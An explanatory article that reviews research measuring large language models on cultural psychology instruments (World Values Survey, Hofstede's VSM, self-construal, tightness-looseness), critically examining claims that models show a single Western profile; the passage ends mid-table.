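# Do Large Language Models Have a Single Cultural Psychology Profile?

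## What do cultural psychologists measure, and what would count as a single profile?

Cultural psychologists study how values, habits of thought and sense of self differ between societies. They mainly do this by giving questionnaires and short reasoning tasks to people in many countries and comparing the average scores. Since 2023, researchers have put the same questions to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. Many report that the answers resemble those of people in Western countries. This raises the question of whether an LLM has a cultural profile, meaning a pattern of scores across several cultural measures that can be compared with the averages of human populations. The answer depends on what these measures capture in people, which is less settled than the published country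 rankings suggest.

### The term WEIRD

WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced the label in *The Weirdest People in the World?* for the societies that supply most participants in psychology studies, even though researchers reported their results as facts about people in general. They cited an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialized countries, home to 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses.

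A narrow sample matters mainly when populations differ. Henrich and colleagues reviewed comparative studies of visual perception, fairness, reasoning, self-concept and moral judgment, and concluded that WEIRD people often sit at the far end of the human range. They also expected large similarities between societies and found some. For instance, personality questionnaires yield the same five factors in most of 51 countries. They warned against reading their contrasts as a single continuum from WEIRD to non-WEIRD. Calling a language model "WEIRD" can obscure this point, since a model could resemble Americans in one respect and nobody in another.

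### Self, reasoning and norms

A society or person that puts individual goals first is individualist, and one that puts the group's goals first is collectivist. People with an independent self define themselves by their own traits, attitudes and abilities, while people with an interdependent self define themselves by their roles and relationships. The psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama proposed these two kinds of self in 1991 as the poles of a continuum. Henrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which European-American children worked longer at a task when they had made superficial choices about it. Asian-American children were just as motivated when someone they trusted had chosen for them.

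Analytic thinking means separating an object from its surroundings, focusing on its attributes and sorting it by rules. Holistic thinking means attending to the whole scene and explaining events by the relationships within it. For example, when an experimenter changes the background behind an object, East Asian participants recall the object less well than Americans do. Every normal adult can think in both ways, but societies differ in which one people use by default.

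*Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand, 2011) defines tight nations as those with many strong norms and little tolerance of deviant behaviour, and loose nations as those with weak norms and high tolerance. Gelfand's team surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003. Tight nations had on average faced more natural disasters and more territorial threats from their neighbours, and more of them retained the death penalty.

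Western societies vary in tightness, so "loose" is not a synonym for "WEIRD". On Gelfand's index, where a higher score means a tighter society, Pakistan (12.3) and Malaysia (11.8) are the tightest and Ukraine (1.6) and Estonia (2.6) the loosest. The United States scores 5.1, the Netherlands 3.3 and the United Kingdom 6.9, while Norway, at 9.5, is tighter than Japan (8.6) or mainland China (7.9). Across nations, tightness correlates with individualism at −.47, which leaves nearly four fifths of the variation in one unexplained by the other. How people see themselves and how they think seem more closely related. Henrich and colleagues cite evidence that holistic thinking is more common in regions where the interdependent self is more common, and that prompting people to think of themselves as independent can shift them towards analytic thinking.

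### The instruments

The World Values Survey (WVS) is the broadest source. It has run roughly every five years since the 1980s, mostly through face-to-face interviews with representative samples of adults. Its topics range from religion and family to trust, migration and corruption. In one block of questions, respondents rate how justifiable they find acts such as avoiding a fare on public transport. The survey has no total score, so researchers average the answers to each question by country and compare the whole sets of averages. They often compute a cultural distance, which measures how far apart two populations' distributions of answers are.

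The Values Survey Module (VSM) comes from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who derived his dimensions of national culture from surveys of IBM employees and published them in 1980. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) has 24 questions on values, four for each of six dimensions. The individualism items concern an ideal job. Respondents rate how important it would be to have time for their personal or home life (item 1), security of employment (item 4), interesting work (item 6) and a job that family and friends respect (item 9). Answers run from 1, "of utmost importance", to 5, "of very little or no importance". If m stands for a country's mean answer to an item, the weights that Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, list amount to this formula:

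individualism = 35 × (m4 − m1) + 35 × (m9 − m6) + a constant

So a country scores as individualist when its people care more about free time than about job security, and more about interesting work than about their family's opinion of the job. Only differences between answers count, so rating everything as important does not raise the score. But the score is sensitive to individual items. A one-point shift in one item's mean moves it by 35 points, on an index whose published values run roughly from 0 to 100.

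The usual questionnaire for the self is the 24-statement scale that Singelis presented in *The Measurement of Independent and Interdependent Self-Construals* (1994). UBC Sauder's *Self Construal* gives "Speaking up during a class is not a problem for me" as a sample of the independent items. A longer version, which SPARQTools' *Self-Construal Scale* (2022) reproduces in full, has 30 statements, 15 for each kind of self. "I enjoy being unique and different from others in many respects" counts towards independence, and "My happiness depends on the happiness of those around me" towards interdependence. Respondents mark their agreement from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages each set of 15 separately. Singelis held that the two images of the self can coexist in one person, so researchers can't infer one score from the other. Anyone inclined to agree with every statement will score high on both.

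In the "I am" task, or Twenty Statements Test, participants complete 10 or 20 sentences that begin "I am…" instead of rating their agreement with statements. Coders sort the endings into personal attributes ("I am hard-working") and roles or relationships ("I am a daughter"). The score is the share of relational endings. Australians, Americans, Canadians and Swedes write fewer relational endings than Malaysians, East Asians, Cook Islanders or Maasai pastoralists.

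Psychologists test thinking style with the triad task, in which participants see three things and pick the two that belong together. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues) gives the example of shampoo, hair and beard. Pairing hair with beard counts as analytic because they belong to the same category, while pairing hair with shampoo counts as holistic because they are used together. Some researchers report the share of holistic pairs. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, instead use a relational-minus-categorical score, which rises as the pairings become more holistic.

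Gelfand's tightness scale has six statements, among them "People in this country almost always comply with social norms". Respondents answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and the researcher reverses the score for the one statement about freedom to choose one's behaviour. Unlike on the Singelis scale, respondents describe their country rather than themselves. People in some nations agree more readily with statements of any kind, so Gelfand corrected each answer by subtracting the respondent's average across the entire survey. The published scores are these corrected values multiplied by ten, so the American 5.1 is not a point on the 1-to-6 answer scale. Placing a language model among the 33 nations would require the same correction, which needs the model's answers to more than the six tightness items.

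The same study used a more concrete measure. Participants rated how appropriate 12 behaviours, such as arguing, laughing or kissing, would be in each of 15 situations, such as a library or a job interview. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a newer survey built the same way, with 150 combinations of behaviour and situation and more than 25,000 participants in 90 societies.

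### What the human averages leave out

Nationality explains 13% of the variance in people's answers to the tightness scale, and the rest lies between people of the same nation. The national means are still very reliable (.97 on an index that runs to 1) because averaging about 200 people cancels out most individual differences, but they are a poor guide to any one Pakistani or American. A model whose answers match a country's average may therefore not match any actual resident.

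Unlike the WVS, most of the other benchmarks do not use representative samples. Students made up 49% of Gelfand's participants, about 70% of those in the survey that Eriksson and colleagues use, and 79% of those in Gerlach and Eriksson's. Gelfand's US sample was 199 people from Washington, DC, Maryland and Virginia. Her French sample was 111 people around Paris with ties to English-speaking institutions, who took the survey in English. The human triad scores that Atari and colleagues compiled come almost entirely from visitors to a research website, yourmorals.org.

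It is hard to say how much this distorts the picture, but there are some checks. In Gelfand's data, national tightness scores from students correlate at .83 with those from working adults, which is somewhat reassuring. Eriksson and colleagues report a correlation of .98 between student-only and full-sample means, but most of the full sample were students, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed. Their better evidence is that the same survey's national averages for belief in God and two other values correlate at .73 to .85 with averages from representative surveys.

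Some of the instruments are unreliable. Gerlach and Eriksson gave three of the VSM 2013 scales to 22,863 people in 57 countries. They computed Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items of a scale vary together, and for which researchers usually want at least .70. Alpha was .04 for individualism and −.71 for power distance, the acceptance of unequal power. The negative value means that the power distance items tended to correlate negatively with one another. The new individualism scores correlated at only .23 with the scores on Hofstede's website. Restricting the analysis to young female students, to make the samples more alike, did not solve these problems.

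There was probably still a real difference between individualist and collectivist countries. Gerlach and Eriksson also report a meta-analysis by Taras and colleagues, who found that replications using various methods matched Hofstede's original country differences fairly closely, though the match has weakened over time. *Online Supplementary Materials (SOM) for “Individualism-Collectivism”* compares Hofstede's scores for 37 countries with four newer measures of individualism or related values. His scores correlate with the newer ones at .70 to .79, while the newer ones correlate with each other at .81 to .92. The broad ordering of countries therefore holds up, but the four VSM items are a bad way to measure it.

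Individual countries can move a good deal within that ordering. According to the *Frequently asked questions* of The Culture Factor, the consultancy that now publishes Hofstede's scores, the American individualism score dropped significantly when the firm adopted the results of a 56-country study by Michael Minkov and colleagues. Two researchers who compare the same model with "the United States" can reach different conclusions only because they downloaded the scores in different years.

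The textbook contrast between East and West is also somewhat too simple for thinking style, because holistic reasoning is not specifically East Asian. In the studies that Henrich and colleagues review, Arabs, Malaysians, Russians and subsistence farmers in Africa and South America also reason holistically. On a classic test of how much an object's surroundings affect the way people perceive it, Chinese participants scored between Canadians and Arabs. Migratory foragers were close to Westerners. Thinking style also varies within countries, between northern and southern Italians and between people in Hokkaido and the rest of Japan. A model found to be "less holistic than the Chinese" could therefore resemble many different groups.

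### Putting a questionnaire to a model

A researcher uses the developer's programming interface to send the model a prompt with the question and the permitted answers, then records the reply. An LLM draws each next word from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a 2 one time and a 4 the next. Researchers therefore repeat the question and average the answers. Atari and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each WVS question, to approach the size of a national sample. Hu and colleagues ran each task 100 times in each condition. Eriksson and colleagues asked five times about each scenario in each society and discarded any reply that was not just a number.

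The spread in a thousand answers from one model reflects how the model distributes probability over possible replies, which need not resemble the disagreement among a thousand Canadians. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* describes the VSM as a set of questions for comparing scores across groups, and the VSM manual recommends at least 50 respondents per country. It isn't obvious what would count as the group when one model answers 50 times.

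What a result measures depends on the wording of the prompt. If the prompt names no country, culture or person, the answers make up the model's default profile. A country prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person from Japan or to estimate how Japanese people would answer, shows the model's picture of Japan. Studies sometimes mix different kinds of question. For the "I am" task, Atari and colleagues asked the model for ten ways "an average person" might identify themselves, so the model's description of people in general was set beside scores from people describing themselves.

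The last step is to compare the model's ratings with human means, and the result depends on the statistic used. Suppose a model rates every behaviour exactly one point more acceptable than Japanese respondents do on a six-point scale. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is a perfect 1, because the model puts the behaviours in the same order with the same gaps. But the average distance between them is a full point, which is large on that scale. Correlation captures only the pattern of answers, while distance also reflects their level. If a researcher reports only one of the two, the same model can look close to Japanese respondents or far from them, depending on which one is reported.

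### Four claims inside "a single profile"

When people say that LLMs have a Western profile, they may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

The most basic claim is that a model's default answers resemble those of one group of societies. Finding the country nearest to the model is not enough to show this, because even a set of random answers has a nearest country. The model should be clearly closer to the members of the group than to other societies, and about as close to them as they are to each other. A model that is closer to Western societies than to others, but meets only that first condition, is an outlier and not a member of the Western group.

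A single profile also implies that different instruments agree. The constructs are only loosely correlated in people, so agreement cannot mean an extreme score on every measure. A model that resembled Americans would describe the self through personal traits, pair hair with beard, and score as moderately loose, at around 5 on Gelfand's index, where the 33-nation average is 6.5. A model that gave American answers to the WVS and Pakistani answers about norms would not have a single profile, even if each result were robust. Some of the scales are weak, however, so a mismatch on the VSM may be due to flaws in the VSM itself.

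A claim about LLMs in general also requires that different models agree. Most of the early evidence is about OpenAI's GPT models, and agreement among those is weak support because they are likely to share training text and methods. Comparing models from different companies and countries is a better test. Hu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, from the United States, and ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu.

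Finally, a single profile should stay the same when the prompt language changes. Hu and colleagues gave both models their tasks in English and Chinese, so they can separate the effect of a model's origin from the effect of the language. If Chinese prompts made a model more interdependent, more holistic and tighter together, it would have a second profile, somewhat as psychologists have proposed for bilingual people. If only a few answers changed, in no consistent direction, the translation would be a more likely cause. Gelfand had a second translator turn each version of her survey back into the original language to catch discrepancies. Geert Hofstede BV posts 23 translations of its *VSM 2013* that researchers have sent in, without quality control.

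None of these claims implies another. All models might give similar answers that resemble those of no human society. A model might answer every instrument like Americans in English and like Chinese people in Chinese, which would give it two coherent profiles. Or its values might be Western in every language while its answers to the triad task changed from prompt to prompt.

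## Do models answer value surveys like people in Western countries?

Much of the evidence that models hold Western values comes from tests that use the World Values Survey. In the broadest early test, in 2023, Atari and colleagues put the survey's questions to a model they call "GPT", without giving the version. They describe GPT-4 as the latest model behind ChatGPT, so they tested either GPT-4 or an older model. Their results are now out of date, but researchers still cite them as evidence about language models in general.

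### GPT among 65 nations

The human answers came from the survey's seventh wave, which ran from mid-2017 to early 2022. After cleaning the data, Atari and colleagues had 262 variables and 94,278 respondents in 65 nations to compare with GPT's 1,000 answers per question. They put the variables on a common scale so that a question with ten answer options would not outweigh one with four. Then they ran a cluster analysis, which groups the most similar populations first and merges those groups into larger ones.

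GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away. The researchers repeated the comparison on six narrower sets of questions, including ones on happiness, trust and economic values, and found similar results. GPT was especially close to WEIRD populations on political attitudes.

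They also ran a principal components analysis, which replaces many correlated variables with a few composite scales, or components, ordered by how much of the variation each one captures. GPT was again close to the Western countries on the first two components, but on the third and fourth it was an outlier among the human populations. The first two together captured only 34.3% of the variation, so a chart of them leaves out most of the ways GPT could differ from Americans.

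Their main result is that the further a nation is culturally from the United States, the less its people tend to answer like GPT. They measured each nation's similarity to GPT by correlating its average answers with GPT's across all the variables. They then correlated these similarity scores with each nation's cultural distance from the United States, which other researchers had published for 49 of the nations. The correlation was −.70, or −.72 when based on ranks, and the relationship held after a correction for the fact that neighbouring countries tend to be alike.

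A country's similarity to GPT was even more closely related to its level of development. The correlation was .85 with the UN's Human Development Index, .85 with GDP per head and .69 with the share of people who use the internet. "Developed" describes the countries most similar to GPT at least as well as "Western" does, which might help explain why Uruguay is among them.

### How an outlier can have Western neighbours

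The −.70 means that similarity to GPT falls with distance from the United States, but it does not show how similar any nation is to GPT. If every nation's similarity score were .3 lower, the second step would still give −.70.

The scores themselves are also correlations, which ignore the level of the answers. Suppose people rate how justifiable three acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and two countries and a model give these invented averages:

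| | Avoiding a fare | Abortion | Homosexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Country B | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Model | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The model's answers correlate perfectly with country A's because both rise by two points from each act to the next, but each of the model's answers is three points higher. The distance between two sets of answers is the square root of the sum of the three squared differences. By this measure, the model is 5.2 from country A and 8.1 from country B, while the two countries are only 4.6 apart.

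Country A is the closest country to the model, but it is closer to country B than to the model. A researcher who looked only for the closest country would pick country A and miss that the model lies outside the range of both countries.

GPT in 2023 was probably in a similar position, as an outlier on the Western side of the human range. It was closer to rich, mostly Western countries than to others, but on at least two components it was farther from them than they were from each other.

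### The Inglehart–Welzel map

Many later studies use a much shorter test. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarized national values on a map with two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, obedience and family norms, to secular-rational ones.

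A country's place on the map depends on ten items. Eight are single questions, on happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride. The ninth is an index of whether people rank free speech and a say in government above order and stable prices. The tenth reflects whether they want children to learn independence and determination or obedience and religious faith. Researchers standardize the answers, extract two principal components and rescale them:

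self-expression = 1.81 × component 1 + 0.38

secular-rational = 1.61 × component 2 − 0.01

Component scores average zero, so the middle of the map is at about (0.4, 0). The same formula turns a model's ten answers into a point on the map, as if the model were a country.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models on the map in this way. The final version, published in 2024, covers models from GPT-3, released in 2020, to GPT-4o, released in May 2024. They compared the models with 107 countries and territories from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The prompts were in English and told the model it was "an average human being" answering a survey. They averaged the results over ten wordings, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", for every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI had withdrawn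 by then.

All five models fell on the self-expression side, closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was nearest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and Andorra, at 0.21. GPT-4-turbo was nearest to the Netherlands (0.21), GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden (0.24) and GPT-4 to Australia (0.86). Jordan was the furthest country from each of these four models, at distances of 4.10 to 5.14. The models differed more on the vertical axis, where Tao and colleagues found no trend from older to newer models.

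These short distances do not necessarily contradict the finding that GPT was an outlier, because a map with two axes cannot show how a model differs from people on other dimensions. GPT-4o matched Finland on two summary scores drawn from ten items, but it might not match on other questions in the survey.

Most people don't live in Northern Europe or the English-speaking countries. The average human being's answers would fall near the middle of the map, so a model's answers that fall near those countries may reflect a mistaken picture of humanity as much as any values of its own.

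### Naming the country

Tao and colleagues then told each model that it was a person born and living in each of the 107 countries in turn. For the three later models, this prompt brought the answers closer to the real ones for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo. The average distance between the model's answers and the real ones fell from 2.42 to 1.57 for GPT-4o, and by similar amounts for the other two.

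The percentages are less informative than the distances. GPT-3 moved closer to 80% of countries, a larger share than GPT-4o, but its average distance only fell from 2.39 to 2.11, so many of its improvements must have been tiny. GPT-4o's average distance of 1.57 is still large, roughly the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

The gains were also very uneven. When GPT-4o was asked to answer as someone from a given country, its distance from Jordan shrank from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland grew from 0.20 to 2.43. Its answers also moved away from those of Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland, which had been close by default. So the default's closeness to these countries did not come from an accurate picture of how people there answer.

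### Models from other developers

All of these models came from OpenAI. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with Llama-3 from Meta, Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba, and BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages. The study used the full World Values Survey. Its prompt gave the question and the options, then ended with "my answer would be" for the model to complete. It did not mention an average human being.

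For each question they compared the spread of a model's answers with the spread of answers in each country. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon similarity, is high when two sets of probabilities overlap, so unlike a correlation it registers differences in level. They ranked the countries by their similarity to the model, and then ranked them again on each part of the WEIRD label, using membership of the West, years of schooling, industrial competitiveness, income per head and political rights. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, gave these results:

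| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | .28 | .25 | .23 | .11 | .14 |
| Educated | .24 | .25 | .26 | .16 | .20 |
| Industrialized | .15 | .17 | .17 | .13 | .11 |
| Rich | .17 | .16 | .18 | .15 | .17 |
| Democratic | .42 | .40 | .38 | .30 | .30 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 was the most WEIRD of the five models and BLOOM the least. When they combined the five parts of WEIRD into one score, all five models' answers were closer to people's answers in countries with higher scores. The gap shrank faster with rising scores for GPT-3.5 (a slope of −0.91) than for BLOOM (−0.66), but GPT-4 and Llama-3 were very close to GPT-3.5.

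None of the correlations is very strong. Ignoring ties, a tau of .42 means that the more democratic country answered more like GPT-3.5 in about 71% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For income the figure is under 60%, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation of .85 between GDP and similarity that Atari and colleagues reported. Kendall's tau tends to be lower than an ordinary correlation on the same data, but not by that much. The two teams used different models and prompts, and one measured the pattern of answers while the other measured overlap. The lean towards Western societies appears with both methods, but the link with wealth may depend on which one is used.

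Zhou and colleagues credit BLOOM's low scores to its multilingual training. That is plausible, but a model that answers partly at random would also give answers less like those of people in Western countries, and the correlations are consistent with either explanation.

The answers to individual questions suggest why GPT-3.5 matches Western countries. Asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, it answered "never", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan. It agreed that immigration strengthens cultural diversity, as did 71% of the Dutch but only 19% of Iraqis. A company that trains an assistant not to condone violence or prejudice will get such answers even if it isn't trying to match any particular country.

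This is also why Zhou and colleagues do not regard WEIRD answers as simply a fault. They had three models judge whether each answer conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and at least two of the three found a conflict in 15.6% of BLOOM's answers and 11.9% of GPT-4's. They infer that less WEIRD models are more likely to give discriminatory answers. The evidence for a general trade-off is weak, though, because GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model, had almost the same rate (13.9%) as Qwen (14.0%).

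### Has the default position moved?

Studies from 2026 still find models on the self-expression side of the map. The newest models look less specifically Northern European than GPT-4o did, although differences in method could explain much of that change.

In the closest repeat of the earlier work, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) applied Tao and colleagues' procedure to 12 models, most of them small or several years old. GPT-4o landed at (3.66, 0.18), near the average position that Tao and colleagues had reported for GPT models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the set, landed at (1.28, 0.39), only about one unit from the middle of the map, compared with more than three for GPT-4o.

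This is not enough evidence of a trend, because a model's position can depend on how the prompt is worded. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative, one model, Mistral-7B, moved by 2.4 units, which equals the horizontal gap between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's answer to the question on homosexuality, one of the ten that determine its position, changed in 25 of 29 rewordings.

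Two of the 12 models refused to answer some questions, so they have no position on the map. The other ten, including four from Chinese developers, all fell in the self-expression half. Nguyen and Ahmad count this as a replication of the Western bias, but this is a loose test, because two models in that half can still have very different values as measured by the map. Qwen2.5-3B, at (1.81, 3.96), is about 4.2 units from GPT-4o, slightly more than the distance that Tao and colleagues measured between GPT-4o and Jordan.

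Other sets of models look more alike. Rajesh (2026), in *Prompt and Prejudice*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, tested eight models and found that their default answers filled a much narrower region than those of the eight comparison countries. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, told five open-weight (downloadable) models, including Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, to answer as members of 234 occupations. Averaged across the models, most occupational fields stayed on the self-expression side, with the densest group around Protestant Europe. Accounting and cybersecurity moved towards the secular end, near the East Asian countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that answers given as a "typical person" fall in the Catholic European zone instead.

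In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested the most recent models covered here: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They built the two axes from simple averages of standardized items, so their distances are on a smaller scale, on which the average country is 0.40 from the centre. They also asked each model to estimate what share of "a population of adults" would choose each option, rather than to answer the survey itself.

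When the prompt named no country, the models' estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 away from the real positions of the 40 countries in the study. A model that placed the population at the centre of the map would have been off by an average of 0.40. So these models, too, give skewed estimates of people in general.

The skew is not towards Northern Europe, though. Daryani and colleagues list the five countries that each model placed closest to its unnamed population. Argentina and Uruguay are on all four lists, and the United States, Taiwan and Chile are on three each. Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were in the sample but are on none of the lists. The sample had no Nordic countries, so we can't tell from this study how close Finland or Sweden would have come.

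The default may have shifted towards the middle of the map since GPT-4o, or asking a model to estimate a population's answers may produce more moderate results than asking it to answer as an average human being. Daryani and colleagues only asked models to estimate a population's answers, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

Naming the country in the prompt seems to work better than it used to. It removed 61% to 71% of the error for these four models, compared with 35% to 39% for GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o in the study by Tao and colleagues. Part of the gain may come from asking for an estimate of the population's answers instead of one person's answer. Claude made countries too similar on both axes and Qwen did so on one, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini spread them about as widely as the survey does.

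Some of the default lean remains even when the prompt names a country. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Qwen all placed countries somewhat too far towards self-expression, and only Gemini did not. The models' placements were also out of date, matching a survey on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan were four of the five countries with the largest errors. The average error for Thailand was 0.40, no better than the error expected from placing a typical country at the centre of the map.

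## Do models score as individualists, and does it matter where they were built?

The World Values Survey has no scale for individualism, one of the main traits psychologists use to contrast Western and East Asian societies. To measure it in language models, researchers have used Hofstede's four items about the ideal job, two questionnaires that ask how much the respondent agrees with statements, and the "I am" task. Several of these studies include models from Chinese companies, so they also offer evidence on whether a model resembles people in its developer's country.

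### From four answers to a score

Hofstede's formula sets the rating for job security against the one for free time, and the rating for a respected job against the one for interesting work. Suppose a model's ratings, where 1 means most important, average 2.0 for job security, 1.5 for free time, 3.0 for a respected job and 1.5 for interesting work. Its score is then:

individualism = 35 × (2.0 − 1.5) + 35 × (3.0 − 1.5) + C = 70 + C

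The researcher chooses the constant, C. According to *CulFiT* (2025), a paper on training models in cultural awareness, C can shift scores into the range from 0 to 100 or anchor new data to Hofstede's old data, using a group that appears in both. For instance, if a new sample of Americans scored 60 before the constant was added, a C of 31 would raise them to Hofstede's published American score of 91. Adding 31 to the other groups' scores would then put them on the same scale.

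Studies of language models usually have no such group, so researchers choose a value for C. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) sets it to 0, while two papers by the same pair of researchers, described below, use 6.95 and 11.5. With these values, the invented model above would score 70, 76.95 or 81.5. The constants behind the published country scores are unknown. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, therefore treat the distance between a model's score and a country's as undefined, however many answers the model gives.

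The same problem arises in studies of people. In 2012 two researchers reported being surprised that Arab students at a university in the United Arab Emirates scored differently from the Arab IBM employees in Hofstede's data from around 1970. Hofstede replied that studies of new populations "cannot be expected to replicate the country scores". He wrote that they usually do replicate the differences between countries, as long as the samples match in everything except nationality. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of an Italian chef and a Japanese engineer, whose answers the survey cannot compare because they differ in occupation as well as nationality. A language model has no occupation or age to match.

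### Eight models on Hofstede's scale

In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave the full 24-item survey to eight models, 50 times for each prompt. The default prompt told the model it was "an average person answering a survey question". Six other prompts added a country, such as "from the United States". The researchers compared each model with the published scores for each country by adding up the gaps on all six of Hofstede's dimensions. The United States and China are about 237 points apart on this measure.

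The first three columns of numbers below show individualism scores. The published scores are 91 for the United States and 20 for China. The last two columns show the total distance of the default answers from each country.

| Model | No country | As an American | As a Chinese person | Distance to US | Distance to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 104 | 104 | 42 | 52 | 258 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80 | 66 | 7 | 98 | 314 |
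| GPT-5 | 78 | 88 | −1 | 87 | 237 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77 | 76 | 41 | 108 | 223 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 59 | 30 | 195 | 121 |
| Llama 3.1 | 42 | 42 | 7 | 181 | 145 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26 | 27 | −1 | 114 | 161 |
| Mistral Large | 7 | 11 | 14 | 192 | 218 |

By total distance, five of the eight models were closest to the United States of the six countries. These five include both models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and both were further from China than the United States is. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. Mistral Large was closest to Japan, though not very close.

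On individualism alone, however, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Claude Opus 4 and Mistral Large, all from American or French companies, scored closer to China's 20 than to America's 91. Claude Opus 4 was near the United States overall only because the two matched on other dimensions.

Neither reading is reliable, because both depend on the constants Luther and Brown chose. They set each constant so that the highest and lowest scores in their own study would be equally far from 50, so a model's score depends on which other models they tested. If they had left out DeepSeek-V3.1, every other individualism score would have been about 6 points higher. With the constants from their other paper, the same answers from Claude Opus 4 would be 125 points from the United States instead of 114, exceeding the 120-point limit for what they call a "soft alignment" with a country.

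The reported distances are consistent with an American individualism score of 91, but The Culture Factor had already lowered its score for the United States in October 2023. Using the lower score would put Claude Opus 4 closer to the United States on individualism and DeepSeek-V3.1 further away.

### Comparing a model with itself

Subtracting one of a model's scores from another removes the constant. Asseri and Asseri did this with JEV, a model TypeSafe AI released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each answer option and never writes text. They gave it descriptions of 12 Saudi and 12 American respondents, matched by age and gender. In English, the Saudi respondents scored 73.6 points lower on individualism than the American ones, close to the 66-point gap in Hofstede's published scores. In Arabic, the difference was 54.1 points.

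When JEV answered in English with no respondent described, its answers were 61.5 points from the average of its American respondents and 111 from the average of its Saudi ones, across all six dimensions. But JEV differed from the Americans almost entirely in ways unrelated to how the Americans differed from the Saudis. GPT was a similar Western-leaning outlier on the World Values Survey in 2023.

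Claude Opus 4's default individualism score of 26 looks Chinese when compared with published scores, but the model scored 27 when told to answer as an American and −1 when told to answer as a Chinese person. Llama 3.1 scored the same by default as it did when answering as an American. All eight models' default scores were closer to their own American scores than to their Chinese ones, though only barely for GPT-4 and Mistral Large. This is better evidence of an American default than the distances to published scores, because no choice of constant could reverse it.

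The default may be Western rather than American. GPT-5 scored 92 on individualism when answering as a French person and 88 as an American, while GPT-4.1 scored 73 and 76. Luther and Brown also found that all eight models, when told to answer as a French person, came closer to the published American scores than to the French ones, by an average of 72 points across the six dimensions. The models seem to answer as the same rough type of Westerner in both cases, one closer to an American than to a French person.

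Naming a country brought seven of the eight models closer to the six countries taken together. Llama 3.1 was the exception, and its total distance rose from 699 to 962.

It is unclear whether the four items measure individualism at all, since Gerlach and Eriksson found that people's answers to them are only weakly related. In their data from 57 countries, the importance of job security and of a respected job correlated at .40 and .45 with a newer set of individualism scores, while free time and interesting work correlated at −.20 and .01. Luther and Brown describe the individualism dimension in terms of the first two items, and they trace most of the differences between their results to one or two questions per dimension.

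The scores probably reflect something real about how models associate countries with attitudes to work, but they depend on very few answers. Llama 3.1's individualism scores for the seven prompts are all either 42 or 7. A one-point change in the model's rating of a single item would produce exactly that 35-point gap.

### English, Chinese and country prompts

In their second paper, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) asked six models the same questions in English and in Chinese, 20 times per prompt. In each language they used the "average person" prompt alone, then added "from the United States" or "from China". The numbers are total distances from the published scores. The last two columns show results for the "from China" prompts.

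| Model | To US, English | To China, English | To China, Chinese | To China, English, named | To China, Chinese, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 192 | 128 | 228 | 161 | 230 |
| GPT-4.1 | 155 | 240 | 89 | 161 | 93 |
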